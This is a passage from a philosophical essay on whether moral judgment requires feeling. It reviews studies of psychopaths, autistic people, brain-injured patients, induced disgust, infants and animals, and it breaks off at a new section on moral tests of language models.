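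However, Blair's psychopathic offenders treated wearing pajamas to school like hitting, as something that is wrong even if an authority permits it. Someone unmoved by other people's distress would be expected to make the opposite mistake and treat hitting as wrong only while somebody forbids it. *Psychopaths and Blame* (Levy, 2014) describes an explanation based on empathy, in which psychopaths do not feel for victims and so fail to see that suffering is a reason against an act whatever an authority says. This might explain why they see no difference between the two kinds of rule, but not why they would say that both hold regardless of permission. *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment* (May, 2018) mentions a simpler possibility, that the prisoners wanted to show they knew it was wrong to break rules. Prisoners hoping for release would have a reason to do so.

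Blair's result was also hard to repeat. Eggers notes that psychopathic offenders in a follow-up study did rate moral transgressions as more serious than conventional ones, though they still did not distinguish significantly between the two on permissibility or authority.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs*, tested 109 offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy. They told the offenders that the community regarded only half of the acts on a list as moral violations, and asked them to sort the acts, so an offender who called everything a moral violation would do no better than chance. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted the acts.

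This method makes exaggeration pointless, but it may test what offenders know about the community's views rather than what they themselves judge to be wrong. Once they know that the community regards half of the acts as moral violations, they can do well by working out which half. Similarly, an atheist could sort foods by whether a religion permits them without thinking that anyone ought to follow its dietary laws. The newer method may therefore overestimate how far psychopathic offenders accept the community's moral standards, while Blair's may underestimate how well they understand them.

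The total score is also a poor measure of feeling, because it combines callousness with impulsivity and past crimes. When Aharoni and his colleagues analyzed parts of the checklist separately, offenders with greater emotional deficits were somewhat worse at sorting the acts. This gives sentimentalists some support, but offenders with more antisocial traits also did worse, and IQ predicted performance too.

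### Dilemmas and other tests

Psychologists have also asked people with psychopathic traits about moral dilemmas, such as whether to push a stranger in front of a train to save five others. If most people say no because pushing him horrifies them, people who feel less horror should say yes more often. Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro (2011) found this pattern among undergraduates. But Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser (2010) found that psychopathic offenders answered much as other people did, and concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care.

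*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was 0.16 for dilemmas and 0.10 for tests based on Kohlberg's theory, in which people judge which reasons matter most in a hard case. Psychopathy therefore accounted for less than 3% of the variation in answers. In one of the older studies, from 1977, psychopathic participants even gave more advanced reasons than the others.

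A much larger correlation would still not show that psychopaths fail to make moral judgments. A utilitarian philosopher might also say we should push the stranger, and she would be making a moral judgment, whether or not it is correct. Eggers makes the same point about research on brain damage, where an unusual moral judgment can be mistaken for a failure to make one.

However, the dilemmas may not measure the deficit that sentimentalists have in mind. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that they test abstract principles, which someone could apply without caring whether the victim is distressed. The researchers asked separately about causing physical harm and causing emotional distress, and found an effect of psychopathy in their community samples. Some studies may have found no effect because they asked about deaths in trolley dilemmas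 rather than about frightening people.

Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2013) reviewed research that used the moral/conventional task and five other kinds of test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes their tentative conclusion that any deficits in psychopaths' moral judgments are "much more subtle than might be expected from their blatantly abnormal behavior". They added that there may be no specific deficit. This weakens the argument that psychopaths show moral judgment requires feeling. But the tests mostly record what people say, and philosophers disagree about what a psychopath means when he gives the right answer.

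### Knowing that it is wrong and not caring

Suppose a swindler says that taking an old woman's savings is wrong because she would suffer, and that it would be wrong even if the law allowed it. He then takes the money without a qualm. Has he judged that the theft is wrong?

Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong is thereby motivated, at least somewhat, not to do it. Externalists think that a moral judgment motivates people only when combined with a separate desire, such as the desire to do what is right. If the swindler's judgment is sincere and he feels no reluctance at all, internalism is false. His behaviour alone would not refute it, because he might be slightly reluctant but much more greedy, like a smoker who wants to quit but lights another cigarette. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes psychopaths as apparent "walking counterexamples" to internalism,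 a phrase it borrows from the philosopher Adina Roskies.

One internalist reply is that a psychopath uses "wrong" only in Hare's inverted-commas sense, to report what other people call wrong. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine (2007) argued from Blair's findings that psychopaths do not mean what the rest of us mean by moral words. Levy similarly claimed that for a psychopath, robbing someone is no more wrong than double-parking. But Eggers points out that Blair's participants erred in the other direction, treating the equivalent of double-parking as though it were robbery. This would be an odd mistake for people who see no special authority in moral rules.

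A study described in *Beyond Trolleyology* offers a way to test whether people are only reporting what others think. Researchers asked some American online workers whether they personally found certain acts acceptable, and asked others whether society would. Someone who only reports society's view should answer both questions the same way. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differed from others in both their understanding of society's standards and their personal standards. So they do not seem to be merely repeating society's view, at least when asked for their own. But "I find it acceptable" could also mean "I wouldn't mind", which the swindler could say without making a moral judgment.

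Kumar (2016) thinks Blair's studies show that psychopaths grasp moral concepts only partly. On his view they make proto moral judgments, which lie somewhere between a full moral judgment and none. So a psychopath is not a clear counterexample to internalism, since he doesn't fully judge that an act is wrong. Kumar still thinks internalism has a problem, because it cannot explain why psychopaths have these deficits. His description is attractive if Blair was right, but the better psychopaths do on Blair's task, the less reason there is to think that their grasp is only partial.

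The remaining possibility is that the swindler makes a full moral judgment but does not care. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) supports this reading. It found that psychopathic traits were related to what people would choose to do, but not to what they judged to be right. The evidence from offenders is more mixed. In *Rational, emotional, or both*, the total psychopathy score had no meaningful relation to moral decisions, but separate parts of the score were related to different decisions.

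Eggers thinks there is something incoherent about using the moral/conventional task to show that psychopaths make no moral judgments. If a psychopath says that hitting would be wrong even with the teacher's permission, he is making a moral judgment, so critics who cite his answer are using a moral judgment as evidence that he makes none. The critics could reply that their evidence is only what he says. If a child calls every animal a dog, we can conclude from her words that she does not know what a dog is, without first deciding that she has strange beliefs about dogs. But a man who says all rules hold regardless of permission might simply have strange beliefs about conventional matters, such as wearing pajamas.

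Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, warns against confusing two kinds of insensitivity to moral reasons, being unaware of them and being unmoved by them. A driver may go through a red light because he cannot tell red from green, or because he sees that it is red and doesn't care. The offenders' answers suggest that they are more like the second driver, although they may also be slightly worse at recognizing moral reasons.

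Internalism could give sentimentalists a separate argument. *Emotion as the Categorical Basis for Moral Thought* (2018) argues that if moral thought involves a disposition to act, something must ground that disposition, as a glass's structure grounds its fragility, and that emotion plays this role. But we would first need a reason to accept internalism, and the case of psychopaths cannot provide one. Anyone who says the swindler makes no moral judgment because he is not motivated has assumed internalism, while those who cite him against internalism have assumed that his judgment is genuine.

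Sackris (2021), in *Famine, Affluence, and Amorality*, doubts that all moral judgments are related to motivation in the same way. His example is students who read Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries ought to give much more to famine relief. Some are convinced but give nothing, even though other moral judgments clearly move them. If these students can judge that they ought to give without being moved to do so, then a psychopath's lack of motivation extends to more moral judgments than theirs but is perhaps not different in kind.

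### Autism and regard for reasons

In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), Kennett used autism to argue against the view that moral judgment depends on empathy. She noted that psychopaths and autistic people are both said to lack empathy, yet only psychopaths seem indifferent to morality. Many autistic people care a great deal about doing the right thing. Because they cannot easily tell what others feel, they may look for explicit principles that make sense to them and hold themselves and others to these. Kennett concluded that moral concern can come from a regard for reasons, as Kant thought, and that psychopaths are indifferent to morality because they lack this regard, not because they lack empathy.

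Blair (1996) gave autistic children the moral/conventional task and found that they drew the distinction, at least if they were high-functioning. He has also argued that people can develop automatic moral attitudes without being good at working out what others think. Kennett allowed that severe autism may impair moral judgment, because someone who does not understand other people's plans and attachments will miss some of the ways they can suffer.

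The objection to Kennett is that "empathy" can mean either recognizing what other people think and feel or caring about them. Autism often makes the first harder, but a person can have trouble with it and still care. Suppose a man jokes about a colleague's divorce and does not notice that he has hurt her. When someone explains this to him, he is mortified and apologizes. Nichols counts autism as evidence for sentimentalism because autistic people still care about others and still draw the moral/conventional distinction.

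Kennett's comparison seems to show that moral judgment does not require ease in reading other people, but it does not show that moral judgment is possible without concern. The contrast with psychopathy is also imperfect, because psychopaths have some trouble recognizing other people's emotions. May cites a meta-analysis of 20 studies in which people with psychopathy and related disorders were worse than others at identifying sad and fearful faces.

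Kennett could answer that some autistic people are moved by the thought that an act is unjustified, whether or not they feel sorry for anyone. A sentimentalist would probably say that being upset by unjustified acts is also a feeling, like Kant's respect for the moral law. So if such people exist, they are a problem for Blair, who relies on aversion to others' distress, but less obviously for a sentimentalist who thinks moral judgment can rest on other emotions.

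### Feeling lost in adulthood

People who lose some of their capacity for feeling as adults, for example through an injury, are a better test than psychopaths of whether emotion is part of moral judgment, because they have already learned what other people mean by "wrong". Psychopathy begins early in life, so a psychopath may never have learned this.

Antonio Damasio and his collaborators studied patients who behaved badly towards others after injury to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that helps to process emotion. This condition is known as acquired sociopathy. Roskies (2003) argued that damage in adulthood mainly impairs these patients' motivation and leaves their moral judgment largely intact. If she is right, their cases are a problem both for internalism and for the view that a working disposition to feel is part of every moral judgment.

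These patients can judge new cases. If a patient hears about a kind of fraud that did not exist when he was injured and explains why it is wrong, he is doing more than remembering. This counts against a reply a sentimentalist might make, that the patients only repeat verdicts they reached before the injury, much as someone who has lost her sense of smell can still say that roses smell nice.

Eggers complains that research in this area often fails to distinguish what patients judge from what they decide to do. Mario Mendez and his colleagues (2005) studied people with frontotemporal dementia, who can also lose much of their emotional responsiveness. They gave unusual answers to some dilemmas, especially those about harming someone directly and personally, but the researchers did not conclude that the patients had stopped making moral judgments.

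The injury also impairs more than feeling. In his later précis, May argues that the term "emotion areas" of the brain is misleading, because these networks also contribute to learning and unconscious inference. So even if some patients did lose the capacity for moral judgment, we would not know whether the loss of feeling was the cause.

### Making people feel disgusted

Other researchers induced extra disgust in ordinary people. In the hypnosis experiment mentioned earlier, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt (2005) tied the disgust to a particular word. When the word appeared in a story about bribery, participants rated the act 91 out of 100 for wrongness on average, compared with 79 when it did not. Simone Schnall and her colleagues (2008) used a dirty desk, a foul smell, an unpleasant film clip or the memory of a disgusting experience. Kendall Eskine and colleagues (2011) used a bitter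 drink.

May lists several limitations of these results, which seem impressive at first because the disgust had nothing to do with the acts in the stories. Wheatley and Haidt used only people who were easy to hypnotize, and Schnall's team found the effect mainly in people who were unusually aware of their bodily sensations. In most of the stories, disgust made no detectable difference. Even in the bribery story, both groups thought the act was clearly wrong.

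Later work has weakened the evidence from these experiments. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015), who carried out the meta-analysis that found such a small average effect, found no effect in the unpublished experiments. Eric Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with the bitter drink and could not reproduce the original finding.

Prinz and Angelika Seidel tested other emotions by playing irritating noise to make people angry and cheerful classical music to make them happy. Anger made condemnation slightly harsher, and happiness slightly increased praise. In some cases the average answer moved from around the middle of the scale to just past it, which Prinz could describe as a change from no moral judgment to a moral judgment. May replies that such small shifts, in a few studies from one laboratory, do not show much.

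Even large effects would not show that moral judgment requires feeling. Salt changes the taste of soup, but people can make soup without it. To test whether feeling is necessary, researchers would have to remove it and see whether the judgment disappears. Eggers also notices a tension in using these experiments to argue that emotions constitute moral judgments. If disgust causes a judgment, the judgment must be something other than that disgust. Prinz could say that the disgust strengthens a second emotion, which is the judgment, but the experiments do not show this, since feelings can influence ordinary beliefs too, as when fear of flying makes a crash seem more likely.

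Prinz also cites evidence from people who cannot explain their verdicts. Haidt told students about a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, who have sex once and use two kinds of contraception. Many students still condemned them after an interviewer had rejected all their reasons, and Prinz concludes that emotion was enough for their judgment. Eggers doubts that the students had run out of reasons. One participant worried that a baby might be deformed, and when the interviewer mentioned the contraception, the participant answered that the safest sex is abstinence. The participant may still have been worried about pregnancy after the interviewer dismissed that concern.

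### Emotion without empathy

Many of these findings concern empathy and other emotions together, but Prinz thinks moral judgment needs emotions such as anger and guilt, and not empathy.

*Against Empathy* relies partly on cases in which there is nobody to empathize with. If someone steals your bicycle, you can think he wronged you without sharing anyone else's pain, since you are the victim. People also condemn acts they believe have no victim, such as some of those in Haidt's interviews.

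These cases show that a person can judge an act wrong without empathizing at the time. But she may still have first learned to object to theft by empathizing with other victims. Prinz answers that punishment and imitation can teach her the same lesson.

Psychopaths lack empathy and behave badly, but this does not show that moral judgment requires empathy, because the lack of empathy may not be their main problem. Prinz points out that their other emotions, including fear and sadness, are shallow too. A child who is hardly frightened by punishment, and not much saddened when her parents are disappointed in her, will learn little from either. May independently mentions that psychopaths have difficulty learning from punishment.

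Prinz's own account, however, requires someone who makes a moral judgment to be disposed to feel guilt as well as anger. A psychopath might fly into a rage when someone robs another prisoner and say that the robbery would be wrong in any prison, even if the guards allowed it, but feel no guilt if he did it himself. On Prinz's view, he has not made a moral judgment. This is awkward because, although he may be a hypocrite, calling someone a hypocrite normally assumes that he makes moral judgments and fails to apply them to himself.

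### Is feeling needed to learn what "wrong" means?

Sentimentalists can make the weaker, developmental claim that people need feeling to acquire moral concepts but not each time they use them. Nichols's theory already allows this. The claim is also compatible with Roskies's view of patients who keep their moral judgment after an injury in adulthood.

The most direct evidence comes from a study by Steven Anderson and his colleagues (1999) of two adults who had suffered damage to the prefrontal cortex in infancy. Unlike people injured as adults, these two judged social dilemmas from an entirely self-centred point of view, and both had stolen and been violent. Eggers considers this the strongest evidence that emotion is necessary for moral judgment, but not strong enough. There were only two patients, and both also had trouble planning and learning from the consequences of their actions. Perhaps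 they never learned moral rules for the same reason that they struggled with other complicated procedures.

May, a rationalist, accepts that normal moral development might need emotion. Small children cannot attend to everything or follow complicated arguments, so they rely on feelings to direct their attention. A toddler who is upset by another child's crying looks at the child and may notice that somebody has just taken his toy. On May's account, the feeling helps the toddler gather the information from which she learns that taking toys is wrong.

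But this does not make feeling indispensable. Most people might learn to make moral judgments with the help of feeling, while a few learn without it. If feeling matters because it draws a child's attention to the right things, patient explanation or an unusual interest in rules might do the same for some people. The autistic people Kennett describes may have learned this way, though they may also have had plenty of feeling to learn from.

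The research on psychopathy suggests that people can learn to use moral concepts fairly well without a normal amount of feeling. Otherwise, offenders with severe emotional deficits should do much worse on these tests than they do. But psychopaths do have some feelings. They can get angry or feel pleased with themselves, and some may occasionally have felt sorry for someone. A sentimentalist could say that a little feeling in childhood was enough for them to learn moral concepts. These studies can't rule that out, because none of them includes a person who grew up without any feeling.

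May and Eggers both argue convincingly that the evidence does not show feeling to be necessary for mature moral judgment. It does not follow that anyone has made a moral judgment without feeling. May cites research in which people's quick moral judgments were not strongly correlated with the emotions they experienced, which counts against Prinz's claim that studies always find emotion when people judge morally. But participants may also have had faint feelings that they did not report. In his précis, May suggests that some slight feeling accompanies inference in general. If so, people may never judge anything without feeling, but this would apply to non-moral judgments too, such as those about the price of a bicycle.

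## Is sensitivity to others' suffering enough?

Even if moral judgment requires some feeling, it may also require something else. We can try to find out from babies and other animals, but not from patients and prisoners, nearly all of whom grew up surrounded by rules and learned to talk about them. Some babies and animals seem to respond to another's suffering or frustration, though they have no words for right and wrong and show no clear sign of accepting norms. If sensitivity to harm and empathy are enough for moral judgment, some of these creatures make moral judgments.

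### The climber on the hill

For *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with big eyes that tried to climb a hill and failed. Sometimes a second shape pushed it up from below, and sometimes a third shape pushed it back down. An experimenter then offered each baby the helper and the hinderer. All 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper, as did 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds. Other babies preferred a helper to a neutral shape and a neutral shape to a hinderer, so they seem to have both liked helpers and disliked hinderers.

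The science journalist Jason Goldman quotes the psychologists' claim that the baby's reactions have one crucial component of genuine moral judgments. Nobody had helped or hindered her, so she was reacting to what strangers did to each other.

Babies may have chosen the helper because they like bouncing, since the climber bounced up and down when it reached the top. Damian Scarf and colleagues (2012) made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, and babies then tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin answered that in Scarf's version the climber's eyes did not point up the hill, so the babies may not have understood what it was trying to do.

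*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports a much larger test, in which Hamlin took part. Researchers at 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 babies aged between five and a half and ten and a half months, and got usable results from 567. Only 49.34% preferred the helper, about what chance would produce. In a comparison condition, the characters pushed an inanimate object, and 55.85% of babies preferred the one that pushed it up, which also did not differ reliably from chance.

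One failed replication, even a large one, does not invalidate all the other studies. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, a later meta-analysis, combines 181 results from 4,036 children up to 32 months old and estimates that 64% prefer characters who help, comfort or share fairly. But larger studies found smaller effects, which often happens when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, although the analysis found no evidence of that here. Results also differed between live shows and films, which may partly explain why the replication, whose 37 laboratories used films, found something different. Babies probably have a modest preference for kind characters in some settings, but the hill experiment is no longer good evidence for it.

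If the preference is real, it shows that a baby can tell characters apart by how they treat others, and that this affects her even when she has nothing at stake, but not that she thinks the hinderer did something wrong. You can prefer a cheerful waiter to a gloomy one without thinking the gloomy one has wronged anybody. Dahl and Killen (2018), in *A Developmental Perspective on the Origins of Morality in Infancy*, point out that a choice between two puppets is only relative, so a baby might like both. Babies also prefer puppets that share their taste in food. It is also unclear how babies interpret the push up the hill, since Schlingloff-Nemecz, Tatone and Csibra (2023), in *The Representation of Third-Party Helping Interactions in Infancy*, argue that nobody has explained how infants come to understand helping.

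Babies' own behaviour also makes it hard to credit them with a general concern about harm. According to Dahl and Killen, children become more helpful early in their second year, but they also hit and kick people more often, sometimes for no apparent reason and without seeming angry.

Studies of fairness come a little closer to norms. In a typical one, a cartoon animal hands out strawberries to two others, and researchers measure how long the baby looks. Babies tend to look longer at unequal distributions, which psychologists take as a sign of surprise. In one study, babies did this at only four months. The effect disappears if the recipients are lifeless objects, or if a screen is removed to reveal unequal piles that nobody handed out. In *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants*, Surian, Parise and Geraci (2025) think babies may have a basic concept of justice.

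However, being surprised by an event is different from thinking it should not have happened. A commuter may be surprised when her train leaves early on a quiet Sunday, whether or not she believes it broke a rule. Surian and colleagues accept this and say the evidence for a sense of obligation in infants is inconclusive. They also mention a study of children aged 12 to 20 months. Swedish children looked longer at unequal distributions, Samburu children in Kenya looked longer at equal ones, and Kikuyu children, also in Kenya, looked equally long at both. If the looking times reflect expectations, the children may have learned some of these from what people around them usually do.

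### Monkeys, rats and chimpanzees

In 1964 the psychiatrist Jules Masserman and his colleagues taught rhesus monkeys to get food by pulling two chains. They then wired one chain so that pulling it also shocked another monkey, which the first could see through a one-way mirror. Ten of the fifteen monkeys came to prefer the other chain, although it gave them only half as much food. One of the others stopped pulling both chains for five days, and another stopped for twelve.

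These monkeys went hungry, so the other monkey's pain clearly mattered to them in some way. But they may only have found its screams and grimaces unpleasant and wanted them to stop, as people do with a car alarm, which would be personal distress rather than concern. Blair cannot use this distinction to deny that the monkeys made moral judgments, though, because a monkey could learn to dislike the thought of pulling the chain just as his toddler learns to dislike the thought of pushing. If that dislike is all it takes to judge an act wrong, the monkeys judged pulling the chain wrong. Most people would probably reject the theory rather than accept that conclusion.

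Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason (2011) shut a rat in a narrow plastic tube and put its cage-mate in the surrounding arena. Only the free rat could open the tube's door. Over twelve days, 23 of 30 free rats learned to open it, compared with 5 of 40 in control conditions, such as when the tube was empty or held a toy rat. The free rats kept opening the door even when the trapped rat could only get out into a separate space. When a second tube held chocolate chips, they opened both tubes and usually left some of the chocolate for the other rat.

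Alan Silberberg and colleagues (2014) suspected that the rats just wanted company. Rats that could never reach the freed animal were slow to learn to open the door, so those in the first experiment may have learned to open it when this brought them a companion, then kept doing it out of habit. A later experiment by Ben-Ami Bartal's team suggests that feeling is involved. Rats on a drug that reduces anxiety still opened tubes for chocolate, but mostly did not free trapped companions. This is hard to explain by a wish for company alone, but it again leaves open whether the undrugged rats were relieving the other rat's distress or their own.

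Consolation is better evidence of concern. In 1979 the primatologists Frans de Waal and Angeline van Roosmalen described how, after a fight between chimpanzees, a bystander would often go over to the loser and embrace her. An animal that merely disliked the screaming could walk away. Orlaith Fraser and colleagues (2008) found that losers scratched themselves less after being consoled, and scratching is a sign of stress in chimpanzees. The bystander may still be acting selfishly, because a chimpanzee that has lost a fight sometimes attacks whoever is nearby, and consoling her might prevent that. But Teresa Romero and colleagues (2010) examined over 3,000 cases and found that chimpanzees mostly consoled their relatives and friends, which fits concern better. Even so, consoling the loser doesn't show that the bystander condemns the winner, since a chimpanzee might embrace a friend who had fallen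 out of a tree in the same way.

Protest at unequal treatment looks more like a complaint. Sarah Brosnan and de Waal (2003) taught capuchin monkeys to trade a stone for a slice of cucumber. The monkeys usually traded willingly, but when a neighbour received a grape, which capuchins much prefer, for the same trade, they often refused to trade or would not eat the cucumber.

Capuchins that refuse cucumber when a partner gets a grape may just have seen the grapes and hoped for one. Jan Engelmann and colleagues (2017) found that chimpanzees were more likely to refuse the worse food when a human handed it out than when a machine did, and suggested that they were disappointed in the human. In 2024 Oded Ritov, Engelmann and others reanalysed data from 23 such studies of various species and found no evidence that animals object to inequality as such. Even if capuchins do object to unequal treatment,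 the one that refuses her cucumber is objecting to getting the worse food herself. The monkey with the grape generally ate it. Brosnan's team later reported that some chimpanzees refused a grape when their partner got only a carrot, which would be closer to a sense of fairness, but this result is unusual.

### De Waal's building blocks and Korsgaard's reply

In *Primates and Philosophers* (2006), de Waal attacks what he calls the veneer theory, the view that humans are selfish by nature and morality is a thin cultural coating. His evidence is that empathy, consolation and reciprocity are older than our species. He calls them building blocks of morality, but he does not think that apes have a full morality.

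De Waal distinguishes three levels of morality. The first is moral sentiments such as empathy, which he thinks we share with other primates. The second is the social pressure a group uses to get its members to cooperate. Apes have some of this, as when a high-ranking chimpanzee breaks up a fight, but humans apply it much more systematically. The third is judgment and reasoning, including the attempt to judge other people's behaviour from a disinterested point of view, and he finds little sign of that in other animals. So his claim is about what morality developed from, and he would not infer that a chimpanzee who consoles another after a fight thinks the fight was wrong.

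In the same book, Korsgaard also rejects the veneer theory, but replies that de Waal makes the gap between humans and other animals too small. On her view, an animal can have a purpose and know what it is doing, but its purposes come from its instincts, desires and emotions, and it cannot step back from these and reject them as people can. Korsgaard thinks morality begins with this ability to govern oneself. More sympathy would make an animal without this ability nicer but not more moral, just as viciousness would not make it immoral.

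Korsgaard seems right that kindness and self-government are different. But people do not usually assess their kind motives before acting on them. A man who sees a child fall into a canal may jump in before he has thought about it, and most of us would say that he acted morally well. Korsgaard can answer that he could have assessed his motive and would have endorsed it. Even so, he did not use that ability on this occasion, and it is the only difference between him and a kind ape.

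### Rowlands and Andrews on the middle ground

The philosopher Mark Rowlands argues in *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012) that the ability to examine one's motives makes less difference than Korsgaard supposes. Her followers say that a creature without this ability is controlled by its motives. Rowlands replies that a person who examines her urge to help relies on thoughts and attitudes that she did not choose, and these could control her in the same way. She could examine them too, but that examination would raise the same problem.

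Rowlands thinks that an animal can act for moral reasons without reflecting on them. It needs an emotion that reliably responds to what is good or bad about a situation. For instance, an elephant may be distressed by another's suffering and try to end it. Rowlands calls such an animal a moral subject, because its reasons are moral, but not a moral agent, because we cannot hold it responsible for what it does. His account excludes a rat that only wants to stop the noise another suffering rat makes, because the suffering itself does not motivate it.

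Rowlands's account plausibly explains some animal kindness, but it is an account of motives. A dog that lies down next to a crying child may be moved by the child's suffering, and the suffering really is bad. This does not show that the dog could think it wrong for someone to ignore the child. So Rowlands could be right about moral motivation even if sensitivity to harm is not enough for moral judgment.

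Kristin Andrews tries to find norms as well as kindness in animals. She and her colleagues look for patterns of behaviour that a community's members maintain socially, for example by teaching, copying or correcting one another. Members might treat some behaviour as "how we do things" without having a concept of obligation or being able to say why they do it. Young chimpanzees copy the adults around them, and different groups have different customs, so Andrews thinks chimpanzees may have a simple form of norm-following.

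Claudia Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues (2015) tested whether chimpanzees notice when another chimpanzee breaks a possible norm. They showed captive chimpanzees films of unfamiliar chimpanzees, including one in which adults killed an infant. The chimpanzees watched this for much longer than films of hunting, nut-cracking or fights between adults, but they did not seem more agitated. Perhaps they recognised that the killing broke a norm but did not much care, because the animals were strangers. They may also have watched longer just because the killing was the most unusual thing they were shown. In an earlier experiment, Katrin Riedl and colleagues (2012) let chimpanzees punish a thief by collapsing the platform that held the stolen food. High-ranking chimpanzees did so when the thief had taken their own food, but not when it had taken another chimpanzee's.

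Norm-following of Andrews's kind is not enough for moral judgment either, since a group could maintain a custom about how to crack nuts in the same way. But suppose a young chimpanzee had both abilities. It has learned from its group not to handle infants roughly, and infants' screams would upset it even if it hadn't. On Nichols's account, it would be quite close to a small child who makes a core moral judgment. It may still lack the thought that rough handling is prohibited, and the evidence so far does not show whether any chimpanzee has this thought.

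### Sheri and the waiting list

Critics of empathy also argue that it cannot be enough because it is biased. Daniel Batson and colleagues (1995) told students about Sheri, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for a charity that would make her last years more comfortable. The students could move her to the top of the list, ahead of children who had greater need or had waited longer. Of the students asked to imagine how she felt, 73% moved her up, compared with 33% of those asked to stay objective.

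Bloom, one of the psychologists who ran the hill experiment, uses this study in *Against Empathy* (2016). He compares empathy to a spotlight that shows us one person vividly and leaves everyone else in the dark. We empathize more with people who are close to us or resemble us, as Hume noticed, and also with people whose faces and names we know. Prinz makes similar criticisms and adds that we empathize more with cute people.

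Animals and babies seem to have some of the same biases. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues (2014) found that white rats freed strangers of their own strain, but freed strangers of an unfamiliar black-and-white strain only if they had lived with a rat of that strain. White rats raised among black-and-white rats freed black-and-white strangers but not white ones. Hamlin and colleagues (2013) let babies choose a snack, then showed them puppets that liked the same snack or a different one. Babies of nine and fourteen months preferred characters who were unkind to the puppets that liked a different snack.

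The evidence on adults varies in quality. In a well-known experiment from 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to donate to famine relief. People gave $2.38 on average when they read about a girl called Rokia, and $1.14 when they read statistics about millions of people. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with a larger sample and found no such effect. But Bloom's argument requires only that people empathize more with some sufferers than with others whose suffering is just as bad, and hardly anyone disputes this.

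A verdict in Sheri's favour can be biased and still be a moral judgment, since moral judgments can be unfair. Batson's students still pose a problem for the sufficiency claim, because those who had favoured the person they empathized with generally agreed that doing so was less fair and less moral. If empathy were all there was to moral judgment, it is hard to see how they could have judged against their own empathy.

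Perhaps the students used more empathy, imagining how the child at the top of the list would feel on losing her place, then how her parents would feel, and so on. This could make them less inclined to favor Sheri, but a list might contain hundreds of children, and nobody can share the feelings of each in turn. Bloom prefers a more detached compassion, combined with reasoning about costs and benefits. That is still sensitivity to harm, and it may be enough for a doctor who wants to reduce suffering as much as she can. But a doctor who thinks a child should come first for having waited longest is not comparing amounts of suffering.

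Hume and Smith offer the common point of view and the impartial spectator as corrections for biases in sympathy, but these corrections may already contain a norm. Hume compares his correction to how we judge size. A distant house looks small, but we allow for the distance and do not call it small. This involves a standard of correct judgment, but not a moral one, and a speaker may adopt it just so that others will understand her. To this extent, Hume can correct for bias without assuming what he is trying to explain. However, the common point of view includes the feelings of everyone affected by a person's character, and someone has to decide who counts. If a farmer is kind to his neighbours and cruel to his pigs, people who consider only the neighbours will approve of him, and people who include the pigs will not. The two groups could still understand each other, so if one says that the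 pigs ought to count, it has gone beyond Hume's reasons for making the correction.

Smith's spectator brings in a norm more openly. When a student thinks her sympathy for Sheri is excessive because someone with no connection to Sheri would not share it, she is treating the spectator's response as the one she should have. This is very like Gibbard's norms about when feelings make sense. The norm need not be about waiting lists, and she may have acquired it by finding that other people objected to her favouritism. But she has to accept it in some sense, because if she only predicted that a spectator would feel differently, she could disregard that and move Sheri up the list anyway.

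### Theft, injections and blame

Sensitivity to harm also does not easily account for wrongs that cause no visible suffering, such as the pickpocket's theft. In research on babies, the closest case is the fairness experiments, where the animal that gets fewer strawberries does not cry. Yet Surian and colleagues mention recent results suggesting that even preschool children may not see unfair sharing as breaking a moral norm. The chimpanzees in Riedl's study did nothing when food was stolen from another chimpanzee, although the victim's loss was obvious.

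An account based on sensitivity to harm must also explain why some harm is justified. Its defender can excuse a nurse whose injection makes a toddler scream, because measles would hurt him more. This explanation works for injections, but not for deserved punishment. Hamlin and colleagues reported in 2011 that eight-month-olds preferred a puppet that took a ball away from a character who had hindered another to a puppet that gave the ball back. Similarly, nine-month-olds in a study by Geraci and Surian looked longer when a character hit a fair distributor with a stick than when it hit an unfair one. These babies may have an early idea of desert, or they may just enjoy seeing bad things happen to characters they dislike. Researchers could test this by showing babies a punishment that is far too harsh. Babies who think in terms of desert should turn against the punisher at some point, whereas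 babies who merely dislike the victim would have no reason to.

Babies pay attention to intentions, which blame requires. They are more patient with an adult who can't give them a toy than with one who teases them by holding it back, and chimpanzees make a similar distinction about food. Ten-month-olds also seem to consider whether a distributor that failed to deliver a strawberry was trying to be fair. But as Darwall describes it, blaming someone also means calling on him to answer for what he did. In experiments where a baby chooses between two puppets, she has no way to make such a demand, or to drop it when she hears a good excuse.

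A slightly older child can put the complaint into words. Surian and colleagues describe a girl called Sofia, still too young to tie her shoes, who shouted on the way to kindergarten that it was not fair that the teacher had favourites. Her father asked why the teacher should not have favourites if she was the boss and liked having them. Sofia replied that the other children would feel bad. She appeals only to their feelings, which a much younger child might already mind. But she also blames the teacher, and does not think that being the boss excuses having favourites.

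## What have tests of language models found?

A language model could easily write what Sofia told her father, that favouritism is unfair because the other children would feel bad. Its training text probably contained thousands of complaints about favouritism, so the sentence is weaker evidence about the model than about Sofia. Researchers have therefore begun to study what changes a model's verdicts and which parts of the network produce them. Few set out to compare sentimentalism with its rivals, but some of their results bear on harm-sensitivity, emotion, norms or endorsement. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, and newer ones may behave differently.

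### Noticing what matters in a story

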